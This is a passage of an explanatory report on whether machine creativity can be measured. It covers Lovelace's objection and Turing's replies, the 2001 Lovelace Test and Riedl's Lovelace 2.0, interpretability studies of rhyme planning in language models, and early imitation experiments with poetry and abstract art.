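# Lovelace-style Turing tests in the arts: whether judges can measure machine creativity, and what a fair panel needs

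## What did Ada Lovelace say machines could not do, and does Turing's reply succeed?

Lovelace-style Turing tests are tests of machine creativity. A computer makes a picture, a piece of music, a poem or a story, and human judges either try to tell it from human work or check whether it meets demands they set beforehand. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that a computing engine cannot originate anything. Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the same paper in which he proposed to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human being. Researchers have since taken her challenge into the arts, but whether a machine's success there refutes Lovelace depends on what she claimed.

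### The Analytical Engine and Lovelace's two passages

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She knew it partly through an article that Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published in French in 1842. Her English version appeared the next year as Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*. The engine stores numbers on columns of discs, each with the ten digits around its rim. To combine two numbers, it moves them into a part called the mill, performs the operation there and sends the result to another column. Punched cards, which Babbage took from the Jacquard loom for weaving patterned cloth, control the sequence. Operation cards select the arithmetic, and variable cards select the columns. Once someone has supplied the cards and the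 starting numbers, the engine goes through all the intermediate steps alone. It must do so without trial or guesswork because it is, according to the *Sketch*, "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton".

Lovelace added her own notes, lettered A to G, to the translation. In Note A she observes that the engine could work on things other than numbers if someone could express the relations between them as operations. If the relations of pitched sounds in harmony and composition allowed this, she writes, the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity. She opens Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate "analytical relations or truths".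 Its job is to help people use what they already know.

The two passages are consistent. Lovelace allowed that a machine could compose but denied that it would originate anything by doing so. She would presumably have credited the originality in such a piece to whoever had turned harmony into operations. Even a good machine-made symphony therefore doesn't count against her view, but a mathematical truth that a machine reached first would, because she said outright that the engine had no power to do that.

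### The objection, premise by premise

Later writers generalised her remark about one engine into what is now called the Lovelace objection, which holds that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do, and so originates nothing. The objection needs three premises to work as an argument against machine art.

1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Whatever people order a machine to do, the machine does not originate.
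3. Creating something requires originating it.

If all three claims hold, machines do not create. Lovelace wrote something close to the first two, but only about the Analytical Engine, and the third is an addition to what she wrote.

The first premise does not distinguish between knowing a procedure and knowing its result, but Lovelace did. In Note F she stresses that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before the engine does, so long as somebody knows the series of operations. She also imagines people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and setting the engine to work on them, to get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubts that this would amount to much more than "philosophical amusement". The premise is therefore true of the engine only if it means that people know the procedure, rather than the result.

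The second premise is most convincing for a machine like the loom. Note F mentions a "beautiful woven portrait" of Jacquard, the loom's inventor, which took 24,000 cards to make. The cards determined where every thread went, and nobody would say that the loom originated the picture. But the same note also describes an algebra problem with ten equations, in which three operation cards replace 330. Lovelace adds that with more equations the same three could replace thousands or millions, so the order can be much shorter than the work it produces. Today a person can type a one-line request for a harbour at dusk and get a finished picture, having decided almost nothing about where the boats go. Someone who commissions a painter is in a similar position, and people credit the painter with what the commission left open. A defender of Lovelace can answer that the program fixes those details even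 though the request does not. But that answer helps only if the programmer knew how to order them, which is the first premise again.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what creating is. This report uses the definition given by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist: a creative idea or artefact is one that is new, surprising and valuable. It can be new to the maker, as when a child works out a proof that mathematicians have known for centuries, or new to history. Boden also distinguished three ways to create. A maker can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, explore what a style's rules permit, or transform a style by changing one of its rules, which allows works that were impossible before. None of these requires a maker to start from nothing. A poet who writes a good sonnet inherits the form, the language and most of the themes. The third premise therefore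 holds if "originating" means producing something new in Boden's sense, but it is false of poets if "originating" means producing something that owes nothing to earlier instruction.

### The imitation game and Turing's replies

Turing came to Lovelace's claim through the question of whether machines can think. He thought that question too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* follows the usual interpretation, in which the machine has to pass for a human and the other player can be a man or a woman. The well-known figure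 of 70 per cent comes from Turing's prediction for the end of the century and is not part of the rules. His first sample question is a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry.

Turing takes up Lovelace as the sixth of nine objections. His quotation from Note G leaves out an important sentence, in which she says the engine cannot anticipate truths. His reply addresses whether machines can only follow orders and whether they can surprise us, but never directly addresses mathematical discovery.

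Turing borrows his first reply from the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had discussed Lovelace's sentence in 1949. Hartree argued that her statement does not rule out building equipment that would "think for itself" or learn; the machines built or planned in her day simply did not seem to have that property. Turing agrees and adds that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed and a suitable program it can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states. The Analytical Engine was universal in this sense, so if any such machine can think for itself, the engine, suitably enlarged and programmed, could have mimicked it. Reading Lovelace's remark as limited to the machines of her day seems right, since she had no grounds for a law about all machines. Turing's argument also applies to current AI systems. They run on digital computers, so nobody can rescue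 the objection by saying that they are a different sort of thing from Babbage's engine.

A variant of the objection states that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing says this can be parried "for a moment" with the saying that there is nothing new under the sun. He asks who can be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that if the laws of nature and the starting conditions settle everything people do, then in one sense people never do anything new either. These replies show that a very strict standard of novelty excludes both humans and machines, but they do not show that machines meet a reasonable standard. Turing's phrase "for a moment" suggests that he knew this.

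Turing prefers a version of the objection in which a machine can never take anyone by surprise, because he can answer it from his own experience. He writes that machines often surprise him, largely because he works out what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". This admission weakens his reply, because surprise of this kind measures the observer's carelessness. Unpredictability is also easy to produce. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answers one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defies anyone to learn from its answers how to predict the rest. Few people would call that program original.

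Turing expects his critic to say that the surprise comes from the observer's own "creative mental act" and earns the machine no credit. He answers that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a creative act whether it comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". But the book is an awkward example for him, because readers who find a book surprising credit its author, and Lovelace's defenders want to credit the machine's maker in the same way.

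Turing's next reply is better. He thinks the belief that machines cannot surprise us rests on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences of that fact too. An example from later in his paper shows the mistake. Only one number between 50 and 200 equals the square of the sum of its digits, but most readers will need a moment to work out that it is 81. Anyone who forgets that consequences have to be worked out will conclude that there is no virtue in doing so, and would then have to say the same of most of mathematics. The reply shows that someone can order a procedure without knowing its result. It shows this more clearly than Turing's appeal to surprise, because it does not depend on anyone's careless arithmetic. But it is stronger against later users of the objection than against Lovelace,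 whose Note F shows that she did not commit the fallacy.

Turing's last reply comes at the end of the paper, in the section on learning machines. Lovelace's view suggests a machine that responds to an idea and then falls quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes. Turing asks whether a machine could instead resemble an atomic pile above critical size, in which one incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that keeps growing. He concedes that such comparisons are not arguments, and turns to how one might build such a machine. He would program something like a child's mind rather than an adult's, then educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. Turing writes that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it "appears strange" to hold that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

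One objection is that somebody wrote the learning rules, and Turing accepts that those stay fixed. The rules that change during learning are more modest and hold only temporarily. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which endures while the laws under it change. He also recommends a random element, since learning is a search among many possible ways of behaving, whereas Menabrea's automaton had to exclude trial and guesswork. For a machine that has learned, the first premise fails even in its modest form, because people know the procedure for teaching it but may not know the procedure by which it now writes a line of verse. This was mostly undemonstrated in 1950. Turing had taught one such child machine "a few things" by methods that he did not consider really successful, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Large language models,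 which acquire their abilities by training on examples, are roughly the type of machine he had in mind.

### Felt emotion, and the charge that surprise is superficial

Two critics, one before Turing's paper and one after it, hold that replies of this sort miss the point. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that to equal a brain, a machine would have to write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and "not only write it but know that it had written it". Because his demand concerns the cause of the poem, he could accept one sonnet and reject another that matched it word for word.

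Turing replies that, taken to the extreme, this view means you could only know that another person thinks by being that person. People usually adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks" instead. He then imagines an oral examination of a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind that comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubts that Jefferson would still call its answers "an easy contrivance".

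The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three ideas in Jefferson's passage: that certainty about a mind requires being that mind, that a mind must be aware of itself, and that intellect requires desire and emotion. Turing's reply is effective against the first. On the other two, the examination provides the kind of evidence that people have about one another. That evidence comes from questioning the poet, so it is not available to a judge who sees only the finished sonnet.

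Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made the second criticism in 2001, when they proposed the Lovelace Test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they called Turing's response to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They grant that computers do things their makers did not intend, because the makers were not clever or careful enough or because the hardware failed. But they hold that no one would want to say the computer had originated something in any of these cases. This is a fair objection to Turing's argument from surprise, and his own account of his surprises supports it. It does not apply to his child machine, because the teacher may not know how the machine works without having been careless.

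According to the encyclopedia, people originate something, in the relevant sense, nearly every time they hold a conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. On that view, the imitation game is a perfectly good test of origination, and it left open whether a computer could do the same. Language models have since shown that one can. But they do it so easily that the encyclopedia's standard seems too low for judging creativity in the arts. A fitting new sentence falls short of a poem that anyone would want to reread, and Bringsjord and colleagues had a different requirement, that the output originate with the machine and not its designer.

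### Three things "originate" can mean

By this point the disputants are using "originate" in at least three senses: producing something no one foresaw, producing something new and valuable (close to Boden's definition), and deserving the credit for what is produced. If Lovelace means that machines produce nothing unforeseen, Turing refutes her, chiefly by exposing the fallacy about consequences. If she means that they produce nothing new and valuable, his child machine is a reason to expect otherwise, but he gives no example of a machine that has done so. On credit, he shows only that the same question arises for people, who are also products of teaching. He calls that line of argument "closed", although he has not won it.

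Lovelace's own example was mathematics, and two results from late 2026 supply the missing instance. The first concerns linear operators, rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat piece of the space that the operator maps into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting most important for mathematical physics, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper that answers no by constructing an operator without one. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the history. An internal version of the company's model Claude obtained the proof on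 14 November; Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with the model on the wording. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the machine-checked version, which passed three separate proof checkers, and confirms that the formal statement is the Hilbert-space problem itself.

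It would be hard to argue that anyone foresaw this. Two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced the opposite answer in 2013, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo claimed the same opposite answer in 2023. Claude did have help from a construction it read while working on the proof, which Matemáticas y sus fronteras says came from an October OpenAI result on a related, more modest problem. That construction keeps certain blocks of the operator apart, whereas Claude's couples copies of a block through small perturbations. In Boden's terms, this looks like combining and exploring, and the outcome was new to history.

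The second result is an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, showed how to find one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using randomness. The best earlier method without randomness was slower by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the question had been a huge open problem for decades and that his wife Dana spent roughly two years on it. He quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as saying that AI, specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully,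 then simplify and clarify it.

Both results are unforeseen, new and valuable, so Lovelace's sentence about analytical truths is false of digital computers now, whatever its merits in 1843. Nobody knew how to order a machine to produce that operator or that algorithm; at most, somebody knew how to ask for it. This is easier to establish in mathematics than in the arts. A proof checker can settle whether an argument is correct, and experts already agree on the value of solving a problem they have worked on for decades. A new poem has no such checker and no value agreed in advance, so somebody has to judge it.

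Neither the results nor the bylines settle who deserves the credit. The paper on invariant subspaces is signed "Claude, Anthropic", while three people signed the paper on spanning trees but attribute its main ideas to a machine. Someone who sides with Lovelace can point out that people built these systems, trained them on human mathematics and confirmed the results, and someone who sides with Turing can reply that human mathematicians also learn from teachers, borrow one another's constructions and have their work checked, yet still get the credit. They disagree about whether credit requires more than producing the work, perhaps understanding it, intending it, or knowing, as Jefferson put it, that one has written it. The proofs cannot settle that disagreement because they would be the same whichever side was right.

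## What do the two Lovelace tests ask of a machine?

Two tests are meant to give people a way to check Lovelace's claim about origination. A machine passes the Lovelace Test of 2001 if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. It passes the Lovelace 2.0 Test of 2014 if it makes a work of a chosen type that meets constraints set by a human evaluator.

### The designer who cannot explain

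Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the 2001 test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* because they thought the structure of the Turing test was "such as to cultivate tricksters". A program in a Turing test only has to make people believe that it has a mind, so its builders learn how to produce that belief. In *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a conference paper from the same year, Bringsjord describes Turing tests as contests between human creators and human judges, with the computation "simply along for the ride". The computer scientist Mark Riedl shares the complaint in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), observing that successful programs fool judges for short periods, partly by evading their questions.

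The Lovelace Test therefore looks at the designer instead of the judge. An artificial agent A, designed by H, passes if and only if:

1. A outputs o;
2. A produced o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

The output can be a story, a conversation or a mathematical proof. H knows how the system works and can "freeze" its parts to inspect them. Bringsjord allows H months, or even a year or two. The substitute for H might be a scientist who watched every step of the construction, so a machine does not pass just because its designer has died or forgotten the details.

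Whether a machine passes depends largely on what counts as an explanation. Bringsjord imagines that a theorem prover called OTTER settles a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades. He says OTTER would still fail, because its designer can explain the result by pointing to the axioms someone typed in, the search procedure and the rules of inference, without retracing the millions of steps in the search. His second version of the definition therefore requires that H be unable to explain the output by appeal to the agent's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. These terms suit programs that store facts as logical formulas, the kind of AI he worked on. He assumed at the time that neural networks would not learn to produce convincing characters by themselves.

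### How BRUTUS fails

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had spent years building a story generator, BRUTUS, and hoped it would one day win what they called the short short story game. In this game, a human and a computer receive the same sentence, such as the one in which Kafka's Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect. Each then writes a story of about 500 words, aiming for as much literary merit as possible. BRUTUS was not close to competing with first-rate authors, though Bringsjord thought some of its stories were rather interesting.

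He gives BRUTUS no credit for originating them. One example is the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." Because research had found that bizarre material engages readers, the programmers gave BRUTUS a stock of strange modifiers, including "bleeding", and a grammar rule for comparisons. The rule combines a noun phrase, a verb phrase and "like" with a strange modifier and a noun that is an analogue of the subject, as suns are of eyes. The sentence is the result of Ferrucci's work on these rules. BRUTUS can repeat the process, and the output did not come from a hardware failure, but BRUTUS does not pass because its designers can explain the output completely.

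They had not expected BRUTUS to be creative. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on digital fiction and games, quotes their book on the program, where they say they "cheerfully operate under the belief that human (literary) creativity is beyond computation" and aim for the appearance of creativity. By their own account, then, BRUTUS is the kind of trick they accuse the Turing test of encouraging, though it does fail their Lovelace test.

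### Impossible to pass, or too easy?

According to Riedl, critics consider the 2001 test unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build a system can also explain what it did, given enough time. Riedl says this also holds for systems that learn, because one can deduce the data needed to produce the output.

The argument works for BRUTUS but is weak for a learning system. The makers of a learning system, like the teacher of Turing's child machine, can know the data without knowing what the system does with them. Riedl also gives the designer "sufficient time", whereas Bringsjord considers more than a couple of years unreasonable.

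With large neural networks, the more pressing worry is that the test is too easy. Alvy (2026), in *El test de Lovelace es una versión más exigente* on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, reports Paul Siemers's argument that current chatbots already pass easily. A chatbot may need between 10^14 and 10^15 calculations to write a 500-word story, and no human could reconstruct those in two years. Siemers suspects that the test measures only unpredictability.

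Bringsjord wanted a short account from OTTER's designer of why the machine produced its output, not a step-by-step reconstruction, so the number of calculations can't settle whether a designer can explain an output. Such accounts are scarce for language models because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produces.

The definition also doesn't require o to be any good. The machine in Bringsjord's illustration writes a "stunningly belletristic" story, but an opaque network could pass with a limerick that doesn't scan, as long as nobody can explain how the network produced it.

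### A partial explanation of one rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) came closer than most to explaining how a machine wrote a line of verse. The team at Anthropic gave the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. The team expected the model to improvise.

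To look inside the model, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of it. The substitute has 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers used it to trace which features had contributed to the word "rabbit", then altered those features in the original model to check that they mattered. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and strengthening a feature for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

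The team then tried to force "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the moon's "gentle light" and originally continued with a "peaceful night". When the team strengthened "green", the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

This explains why the carrot couplet ends in "rabbit" and partly why it contains a simile, but not why the model wrote about hunger. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They say that even their successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Lovelace Test has no rule for partial explanations, because it treats explanation as something a designer either has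 or lacks.

The explanation also doesn't carry over easily to other models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in five open Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both caused the model to write that word and shaped the words leading up to it. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The 14-billion-parameter model did plan in a simpler task, where it had to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. Its internal representation of "accountant" caused it to write "an" first.

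Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the line-break experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. In one trial, he replaced everything the model had computed at that point with the corresponding state from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", since his models were far smaller than Anthropic's and his tools for finding features worked differently. He also points out that Anthropic used a proprietary model and proprietary tools, so no one outside the company has checked the original experiment from end to end. The clause about "H's resources" therefore matters a good deal, because an outside scientist who knew all the published facts about Claude 3.5 Haiku still could not give the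 explanation that its makers can.

Predicting an output is also easier than explaining it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places in a network where a researcher can detect the coming rhyme and places where changing the internal state changes the rhyme. Only the second kind shows that the model uses the information. A designer who could predict every rhyme from the network's internal states might still not know how the model produces them.

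### A verdict that moves while the machine stays the same

Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had written its carrot couplet in late 2024, soon after its release. Its makers could not have explained then how it chose the rhyme, but by the end of March 2025 they could, at least in part. The case for a pass would have weakened because the researchers had better tools, even though the model and the couplet were the same. A company that never studies its models therefore has a better chance of passing than one that does.

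This is a problem for Bringsjord and colleagues, who dismissed Turing's surprises because carelessness could produce them. Carelessness can also leave a designer unable to explain an output. Bringsjord and colleagues could partly answer this by imagining the substitute for H as the most capable investigator possible. But nobody knows what such an investigator would find until someone has done the work, and giving the investigator unlimited time brings back Riedl's objection. As it stands, the test measures the state of neural network research at least as much as it measures the machine.

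### Bringsjord on later systems

Bringsjord has not accepted that opaque networks pass. He discussed the question in 2020 in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, an interview on a website openly committed to human exceptionalism. He expected opponents to argue that, since he had called these systems black boxes, they meet his condition that the developers don't know how the output came about. He agreed that they are black boxes but replied that the tasks are too simple to count. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go with a move that many people called creative. He said a perfect way of playing Go exists in principle, even if nobody can follow how AlphaGo approximates it. He would be impressed by a novel "of the right sort", provided that someone had checked for passages stored in advance.

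The reply adds a condition about the difficulty of the task. Under the 2001 definition, the test is whether H can explain how A produced o, however difficult the task is.

In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, a podcast posted in December 2022, he gave two explicit requirements. The artefact must be remarkable and not anticipated by earlier work, and everyone who knows the system must swear, after looking at all the details, that they have "no clue" how the machine does it. He said that the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and AlphaGo meet neither requirement. He now rejected the black-box argument outright, because engineers set up the learning process and know what data went into it.

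Asking for a remarkable artefact fixes the definition by ruling out the bad limerick. The oath makes the test much harder. Claude 3.5 Haiku would fail because its makers have some clue about its rhymes. If knowing the training data counts as having a clue, every other trained network would fail too. Bringsjord has in effect adopted the position that Riedl described as a flaw.

Some of his predictions have also failed. He said a machine could "absolutely not" turn a single sentence into a coherent, fairly gripping 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. Language models now write coherent stories of that length on request. He also predicted that trained human minds would remain unbeatable in mathematics and the other formal sciences, and said that machines had never made meaningful contributions alongside people there. The operator without an invariant subspace and the fast algorithm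 for spanning trees, both from late 2026, are such contributions.

Whether those results pass the Lovelace Test depends on whether Bringsjord's answer for OTTER also works for them. He could say that Anthropic's engineers know Claude's architecture and the mathematics it was trained on. But OTTER's axioms and rules explain why it would find a proof if one existed and the search ran long enough. Claude's training on human mathematics doesn't explain why it found that particular way of coupling the blocks of an operator. If an explanation of Claude's proof has to meet the same standard as Bringsjord's explanation of OTTER, nobody has yet given one, and the proof has a good claim to pass.

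### Lovelace 2.0: a commission with conditions

Riedl's test leaves the designer out. It has four conditions:

1. The machine must create an artefact o of type t, for example a painting, a poem or a story.
2. The artefact must conform to a set of constraints C, each of which can be any criterion expressible in natural language.
3. A human evaluator, who chose t and C, must be satisfied that o is a valid instance of t and meets C.
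4. A human referee must determine that the combination of t and C is not unrealistic for an average human.

In Riedl's example, the machine must write a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Evaluators can add as many constraints as they like, which makes it unlikely that the machine can copy an existing answer. The referee should be an expert on the type of work and can veto demands that ordinary people could not meet. The result is not judged on aesthetic value and need not be better than what "an average unskilled human can achieve".

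*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) interprets the test as measuring whether a machine responds to the constraints at least as well as an average person. Riedl's procedure does not measure this, because no average person attempts the commission and the referee only estimates what such a person could do. Experts may estimate this badly, which would be easy to check by giving some amateurs the same commissions.

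Riedl expects sceptics to choose constraints they think the machine cannot meet, and to be surprised if it meets them. This is better than Turing's appeal to his own surprise because the sceptic commits to an expectation beforehand, so we cannot attribute the surprise to a hurried calculation.

### Scoring the test

To compare machines, Riedl has each evaluator run a series of challenges. The first has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the machine fails. The machine's score is the number of the first challenge it fails, averaged across evaluators.

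If a machine first fails at 4, 6 and 8 constraints with three evaluators, the formula gives (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6. Riedl calls this "the mean number of challenges passed", but the machine passed only 3, 5 and 7 challenges, an average of 5. The formula also counts the failed challenge, so its result is always one too high. This doesn't affect rankings, but a machine that cannot meet a single constraint scores 1 instead of 0. Subtracting one corrects the error.

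Stopping at the first failure causes a bigger problem. A machine with a 90% chance of passing any challenge, however many constraints it contains, will pass 9 challenges on average before it fails. A machine with a 95% chance will pass 19, so it appears more than twice as creative even though it makes half as many mistakes. If a machine never fails before the evaluator gives up, n is undefined, and this could easily happen with strong current models.

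The count also gives every constraint equal weight, so "include a dog" and "begin every word with the same letter" each add one. Riedl acknowledges that measuring difficulty may need further work, and that his test has no threshold above which a machine counts as intelligent. The score can therefore rank machines that face the same evaluators, but a 6 from one panel may not be equivalent to a 6 from another.

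### How well models meet constraints

In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass, mostly because the programs needed a description of the story's world in advance. Language models don't need one, and they can now easily write the story he proposed about the talking cat. It is less clear how well they do as the number of constraints grows.

*CS4* (2024) tested this with a procedure close to Riedl's, asking language models for stories under a growing number of constraints. It mainly found a trade-off between meeting the constraints and keeping the story coherent. If the constraints are that the main character enjoys reading at home and that something surprising happens at a school, a model could write a smooth story about a girl who loves to read but leave out the home, or it could meet both constraints in sentences that don't belong together. Scores for grammar and likability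 dipped only slightly as constraints increased. The models it tested are now old, so its figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the trade-off matters for anyone running Lovelace 2.0. The only requirement that rules out an incoherent story is that o be "a valid instance of t", so an evaluator who checks only the constraints will pass one.

Rhyming couplets are a small case of the same problem, because the lines have to rhyme and also make sense. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines, the larger models found a rhyme more than half of the time. How a model is prompted can matter as much as which model it is. Jacopin reports that his small models, which were not trained to follow instructions, never rhymed when given a bare prompt but rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt first showed them the pattern. These models are far weaker than the best current systems,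 so the percentages don't indicate what machines can do now. But they show that a machine may fail a challenge because of how the evaluator phrased it. Riedl's rules do not say whether the evaluator may rephrase a commission and try again.

### Creativity or obedience?

Riedl's commission in Lovelace 2.0, like the request for a harbour at dusk, leaves much for the machine to decide. The machine has to work out why the aliens want the boy and what use the cat is. A pass therefore doesn't necessarily support the Lovelace objection, even though the machine is following an evaluator's orders.

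The test ignores these parts. The evaluator checks only whether the story includes the boy, the girl, the aliens and the cat, so a machine that gives the cat a dull role scores as well as one that makes the cat the best thing in the story. Constraints can still force some invention when they conflict, as rhyme and sense do in a sonnet, and satisfying them is a form of what Boden calls exploring a style. Bringsjord would classify this as problem-solving, which he said in 2020 "doesn't cut it" as genuine origination. That seems too strict, since much of what poets do is solve such problems. Even so, a high score seems to be better evidence of flexible understanding than of originality.

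Riedl's rules keep the test fair to machines, but they also make it difficult for an evaluator to ask for originality directly, such as by demanding a plot that nobody has used or a new verse form. The referee may well veto a request for a good new verse form, because an average unskilled person could not be expected to invent one. If the form doesn't have to be good, almost any arbitrary pattern will do. Asking for an ending that moves the reader comes close to the aesthetic judgement that Riedl excludes. The rules therefore exclude the requests that would make originality easiest to see.

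Neither Lovelace test requires anyone to guess who made the work, because the designer in the 2001 test built the machine and the evaluator in Lovelace 2.0 knows that a machine is answering. Builders therefore gain nothing by making the machine pass for a person, which Bringsjord and colleagues criticized the Turing test for rewarding. But the evaluator, who may want the machine to fail, also decides whether the result is satisfactory. Riedl's referee can veto an unfair commission but can't overrule the evaluator's verdict.

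## How is an imitation test with artworks or music set up?

Turing's judge can ask anything, but in most tests with artworks or music the judges receive a set of works and try to say which ones a machine made. The organisers decide how many works to present at once, whether to present music as a score or a recording, which styles to include and whether to let judges make requests, and these decisions largely determine what the result can show.

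### One work at a time, or two

In the single-work format, a judge sees one work and answers "human" or "machine". The inventor Ray Kurzweil used this format for 28 short stanzas of poetry in *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book on intelligent machines. Sixteen came from his program, the Kurzweil Cybernetic Poet, which generated stanzas using a model of word sequences in poems by Percy Bysshe Shelley, T.S. Eliot, William Carlos Williams and Kurzweil himself. The same four people wrote the other twelve.

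Thirteen adults were right 63% of the time on average, and three children 48%. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chapter 24. Meeting 24, Discussion*, the notes for a 2010 course on computer music, gives 48% for all 16 judges, but that is the children's score. Random guessing would give 50%. A judge who answered "computer" every time would have scored 57%, because the program wrote more than half of the stanzas.

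Kurzweil fairly concluded that the program had some success in tricking people, but the set-up helped it. He picked human stanzas that made sense on their own, so judges could not identify the program by its failure to sustain a thought through a whole poem, which he agreed was a harder problem. The program also borrowed good phrases. One of the human stanzas is Eliot's couplet about ragged claws on "the floors of silent seas", and "the silent seas" appears in two of the computer's stanzas. Judges were therefore partly trying to distinguish Eliot's own writing from rearrangements of it, and five of the 16 thought the real couplet was the computer's.

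In the paired format, the judge sees a human work and a machine work together and says which is the machine's. In *Human or Machine* (1966), A. Michael Noll of Bell Telephone Laboratories used Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917), an abstract painting of short black horizontal and vertical bars, as the human work. For the machine work, he programmed a computer to scatter similar bars at random inside a circle, with shorter ones near the top as in the original. He adjusted the program by trial and error until the result looked reasonably close to Mondrian's. He showed both pictures to 100 people, 98 of them Bell employees.

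Only 28% of the judges identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it to the Mondrian. If the judges had seen no difference, about half of them would have guessed right, so many must have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion. The computer's picture was the more random of the two, and Noll found that staff in non-technical jobs strongly associated randomness with human creativity. Only 13% of them were right, compared with 35% of the technical staff. This gap is less certain than Noll thought. He reports a chi-square statistic of 149.8, which is impossible for a two-by-two table of 100 people. Recalculating from his percentages gives a value between 4 and 5, just past the usual threshold for significance.

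All 100 people judged the same pair, so the experiment is good evidence of how Bell's staff saw those two pictures but poor evidence of how they would have judged the program's next one. Noll cautiously described it as a comparison of two patterns that differed in order and randomness, and wrote that people do not generally accept artistic merit as something for a jury to determine. He also described the computer as only a medium under the programmer's complete control, which is close to Lovelace's view.

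In the paired format, a suspicious judge can't attribute every work to a machine, as a judge of single works can. But the judge knows that exactly one of the two works is machine-made, information that someone reading a poem in a magazine doesn't have.

### Score or recording

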